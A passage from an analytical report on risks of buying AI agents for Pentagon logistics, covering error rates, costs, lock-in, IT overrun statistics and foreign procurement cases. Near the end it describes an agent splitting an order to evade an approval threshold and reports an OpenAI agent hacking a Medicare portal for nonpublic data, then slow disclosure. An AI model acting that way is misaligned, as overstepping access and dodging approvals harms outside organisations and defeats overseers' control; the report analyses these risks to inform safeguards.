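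The Army then connects the agent to three more databases. One lists the same pump under a different number, and another counts stock in cases instead of single items. The third updates overnight, so a pump it shows may have left the shelf that morning. The agent can write code to translate between them, but when two records disagree, only the offices that own them can decide which one counts. Each added step also makes an error more likely. If the agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time, a five-step order in the pilot comes out right about 95 percent of the time. With four databases, an order takes 12 steps and comes out right about 89 percent of the time, unless the agent catches some of its own mistakes. Security officials also have to approve a program that can change records in four systems and spend money.

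The next delay in this example comes from an Army rule that requires a second officer to approve parts for certain vehicles. The agent prepares the order in two minutes, but the order then waits two days in the officer's inbox. Unless somebody changes the rule, the mechanic will hardly notice the time the agent saves. Or the officer may start approving whatever arrives, in which case his review would still be required but would no longer catch mistakes.

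At full scale, the agent handles 20,000 orders a day, and about 2,200 of them contain a mistake. A clerk who needs three minutes per order can check 160 in an eight-hour day, so checking them all would take 125 clerks. The Army would probably check a sample, which requires someone who knows how to choose the sample and which errors matter most.

The AI bill grows faster than the number of orders. If a pilot handled 10,000 orders a year and the AI cost $1 per order, the annual bill was $10,000. An order that requires the AI to search four databases might cost $4, so 5 million such orders a year would cost $20 million. A planner who allowed only for the extra orders would have asked for $5 million.

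After three years, the agent's files include thousands of corrections about which part numbers match and which records are unreliable. If the contract lets the vendor keep them, a competitor would have to rediscover them, so the vendor can charge more at renewal. Many of the clerks who could order parts by hand have moved to other jobs. The Army could have ended the pilot in a day, but to drop the agent now it would first have to rebuild its old ordering office, so it has a strong reason to keep even a disappointing agent.

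### Old procedures and scarce experts

The forecast about unchanged procedures is the firmest of the eight, because agents make a bad procedure easier to keep. On ECSS, each exception needed new code, so someone had to negotiate a price for it. An agent can follow a 12-step approval written in plain English, so an official who wants to keep all 12 steps will meet less resistance.

If the agent can fill in the local forms and convert the local numbers with little effort, the Army has a good argument for leaving its rules on clerical steps alone and avoiding the kind of dispute that damaged DIMHRS. The argument fails where a person has to decide something, as with the second officer's signature, or where two services' rules contradict each other. Every exception also gives testers another case to cover.

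The shortage of experts will probably continue because agent programs need people who understand both the model and the job it does, and private companies also want to hire them. In GAO's April 2026 audit of AI purchases, staff buying a network-monitoring tool for the US cybersecurity agency said a shortage of experts had delayed their work.

This forecast is less certain, because AI can do some of the experts' work, such as drafting test cases, reviewing code and looking for gaps in a vendor's proposal. If these abilities keep improving, the shortage may ease well before 2031. But an office that uses a vendor's model to check the same vendor's agent gains little independent judgment. It could use a competitor's model instead, though somebody would still have to decide which errors the Army can tolerate.

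### Requirements, lock-in and running costs

Older programs often fixed too many requirements too early. Buyers of AI agents are more likely to specify too little, because they can change an agent's instructions at any time and see no need to settle them in the contract. The type of agreement adds to the risk. According to GAO, the Pentagon's July 2025 deals with four AI companies are other transaction agreements, which can reduce accountability and transparency.

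Jigsaw, the tanker-planning tool, supports the case for loose requirements because nobody could have specified it well in advance. However, its users could see almost at once whether a refueling plan worked, whereas a depot may not discover a wrong order until the part arrives. The depot's contract therefore needs a written measure of success.

Dependence on one vendor will probably shift from the model to the software and data around it. The Pentagon replaced Claude in about seven months because other companies sold close substitutes, but no competitor sells the corrections that the spare-parts agent has accumulated. An official at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for civilian agencies, told GAO that agencies should avoid committing to the AI equivalents of AltaVista or Ask Jeeves, early search engines that lost to Google. Under White House guidance from April 2025,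 agencies are to encourage proposals that let them move their data and models to another supplier. The best reason to expect less lock-in than on the F-35 is that agents could make switching cheaper by rewriting the connections to a new platform, but this helps only if the buyer has the right to take its data there.

Estimates of what an agent costs to run will probably be wrong more often than estimates of what it costs to build. Falling AI prices could keep many of these running costs within budget, but GSA officials told GAO that new versions of leading models often cost much more than the old ones. Because users want the newest version, the bill can rise even as the price of a given capability falls.

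### Where agents may reduce the damage

Integration should get easier where one office owns the data, because agents can write and test connections quickly. Agents would have helped AOC 10.2 less, because its 48 applications belonged to many offices.

Security approval will probably speed up mainly because Pentagon leaders demand it. Hegseth's order to deploy new models within 30 days gives officials a reason to accept evidence they might once have questioned, so approval will be faster partly because they accept more risk. A serious breach could quickly slow approvals again.

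Small agent projects should also be easier to cancel than ECSS was. Little has been spent on a pilot, and a buyer that pays by use can often stop at any time. But usage charges build up gradually, and officials face no large production decision where they must justify continuing. The software pathway's yearly value assessment could be the point where they do so, if they take it seriously.

Larger sums will give more people a reason to defend a program. According to Lugo and Davis, the Pentagon requested about $1.8 billion for AI in fiscal 2025 and had a $13.4 billion portfolio for AI and autonomy the next year. The second figure includes drones and other vehicles, so the two aren't directly comparable. In its June 2026 report on waste, GAO gives a non-software example of stopping late, in which the Navy spent $1.84 billion starting to modernize four cruisers and then retired them before they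 deployed.

### Whether the causes are peculiar to the Pentagon

Some of the Pentagon's difficulties come from American rules, such as the requirement that planners write budgets two years ahead. If those rules caused most of the failures, private companies and foreign militaries should do much better.

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 information technology projects completed between 2002 and 2014, about half from US government agencies and the rest from companies. Among the 4,677 projects with usable figures, the median ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.0, so the typical project cost about as much as estimated. The mean was 1.8 because a minority had enormous overruns.

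The overruns follow a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are rare but much more common than in a bell curve. If *x* is a project's actual cost divided by its estimate, the probability density above *x* = 2 is proportional to *x*<sup>−2.3</sup>. So among projects that cost at least twice their estimate, the share that exceeds *x* times the estimate is (*x*/2)<sup>−1.3</sup>.

In the sample, 495 projects, or about one in ten, cost more than twice their estimate. The formula implies that 41 percent of such projects will cost at least four times their estimate and 12 percent at least ten times, so a manager whose project has already doubled in cost can't assume that it won't rise much further. DCHRMS, the civilian personnel system, reached almost nine times its estimate, which the formula predicts for about one in seven of the projects that double.

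Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute the pattern to links between a system's components. A fault in one component forces changes in others, and those changes may force more. They showed in a computer simulation that such chain reactions can produce a power law, so the explanation is plausible but not proven. If they are right, an agent that can change records in four databases increases the risk of an extreme failure, because it links systems that used to be separate. Starting small protects only partially. The largest overrun in the sample began as a $1,500 job to customize a workflow and ended up costing $425,000.

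The power law fitted the US government's projects and the companies' projects about equally well, with no statistically significant difference. Public projects had a higher average ratio, 2.1 compared with 1.4 for private ones, but a few extreme cases can change these averages a lot. Removing the $1,500 job alone would lower the average for supply chain systems from 2.2 to about 1.8. The sample probably also makes private companies look better than they are, because only 29 of the 367 firms the researchers approached took part, while agencies had to answer freedom-of-information requests. It also contains no cancelled projects, so a program like ECSS would not appear.

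Britain's experience with Morpheus, a project to replace the army's Bowman radio system, is a closer comparison with the Pentagon. In 2017 the Ministry of Defence hired General Dynamics' British subsidiary to design an open system that other companies could add to. *Upgrading the British Army's Tactical Communications*, from the London defense think tank RUSI, values the contract at £395 million. Cartlidge (2023), then the minister for defense procurement, told Parliament that one of the project's aims was to avoid vendor lock-in. The company missed the December 2020 deadline for a laboratory-tested design, and the ministry ended the contract three years later.

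By then, the ministry had spent about £766 million on Morpheus, according to a minister's letter reported by UK Defence Journal. Another article from the same outlet gives about £828 million, and the ministry has declined to publish a breakdown that might explain the difference. The British army still uses Bowman and now updates it in small steps.

Morpheus had at least three of the Pentagon's problems, although the Pentagon's rules didn't apply to it. Officials took three years to end a late contract, then began reconsidering the requirements because technology had advanced. They also relied on Bowman's existing supplier, General Dynamics, to design the system that would reduce their dependence on that company. General Dynamics kept working on Bowman after the Morpheus contract ended, so delay probably hurt it less than it would have hurt a newcomer. The ministry did better with narrower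 purchases. Cartlidge said a related project began delivering modern radios to training schools four months early, though he was defending the program at the time.

Germany's army is replacing its analog radios with digital ones. Wiegold (2026) reports in *Rechnungshof-Bemerkung zu D-LBO* that federal auditors found the procurement office kept ordering trucks with fittings for analog radios until May 2026. Refitting them will cost at least €84,000 per truck and more than €100 million in total. The manufacturer had pointed out in early 2025 that it could supply modern fittings. The office refused to change the contract because it expected to pay more for the trucks, and it had not secured the right to use the new design. A similar oversight caused the F-35 program's much larger gaps in data rights.

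The German radios have also had problems. According to *Bundeswehr-Digitalfunk* (2026), the military had refitted fewer than 1,000 of 16,000 vehicles by July. ntv's *Pistorius meldet Erfolg bei krisengeschütteltem Digitalfunkprojekt* (2026) reports breakdowns, poor range and faulty software, but also the defense minister's view that the system works. Linnemann's *D-LBO* (2026) reports that the system passed its first operational test that October and that Germany plans to offer NATO a brigade equipped with it from 2027. Late programs can recover, so one bad year may not be enough to call an agent program a failure.

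Two foreign cases can't show how common these problems are abroad, and both are well known because they went badly. Still, together with the data on companies, they suggest that changing American procurement law would remove only some of the causes in the table.

### What acquisition scholars expect

Scholars have published few forecasts specific enough to check. Lugo and Davis are among the more optimistic. They call the Pentagon's software rules "a viable foundation" for iterative delivery and AI testing, and want to amend them rather than start again. The earlier work they review is more pessimistic. The think tank CSIS argues that procurement methods designed for finished software are poorly suited to AI systems that need continual retraining. Dunlap blames entrenched business habits, old certification processes and workforce limits for holding back software reform in general.

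*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* argues that changes in people and organizations will set the pace of AI's effects, which also favors the pessimists, at least for the next few years. GAO considers it too soon to tell which ways of buying AI will work best. Pentagon leaders are more confident than any of these researchers, judging by the 30-day rule. The optimists and pessimists may both be right, because the optimists are mostly writing about the rules for releasing software and the pessimists about the people who have to apply them.

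### Failures with no close precedent

Upgrades sometimes made older military systems worse, but the buyer usually knew when it had installed one. A vendor can update an AI agent's model and make the agent worse without the buyer knowing about the change. Agents that share a model could then start making the same mistake at every depot at once, whereas clerks' mistakes vary by depot and by day. Cost and schedule figures from earlier programs are a poor guide to the losses from such a widespread mistake.

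The earlier programs also don't include a supplier that abruptly ended a service troops were using. Google left Maven in 2018, when the project was about a year old. The Pentagon itself removed Claude, over several months and with substitutes available. A vendor might end service with much less warning because of a bankruptcy, a court order or an objection to how the military was using its product. The Army could prepare by having clerks order parts without the agent one day each month, which would also show how many still know how to do it.

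The least familiar risk is an agent that exceeds its instructions. ECSS might have ordered the wrong pump, but it could not have broken into another organization's database to find a pump. An agent pursuing a goal may take steps that nobody authorized. If orders above $10,000 need approval, it might split a $12,000 order in two to avoid the approval requirement.

In a more serious incident, an OpenAI agent hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The agent was researching medical spending on June 19, 2026, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on documents released to parliament. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It hacked the portal after failing to get nonpublic data from one health agency, and retrieved both public and nonpublic data. OpenAI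 said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records or personal information.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, up to 54 days later, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. OpenAI waited at least another 29 days, until September 10, to tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. It emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw the message the next afternoon. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long' for OpenAI* (Kobie, 2026) describes the prime minister's complaint about the delay.

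A contract could shorten each of these delays, but each would need different terms. A duty to report within 72 hours of discovery would have removed most of the 29 days but none of the 54. To shorten the 54 days, the contract would have to require the vendor to monitor what its agents do on outside systems and review the logs promptly. Naming a duty officer on each side would keep the report out of a public inbox. The contract should also define which incidents must be reported, because serious cases will be hard to find if the vendor reports every failed login.

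An ordinary service contract would probably not have covered the Medicare breach, because OpenAI was running the agent for its own purposes. Pentagon contracts should therefore cover any vendor's agent that gets into a military system without permission, even one used only for internal research. An agency that buys nothing from the company has no contract to rely on, so it would need a law. Australia's government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.
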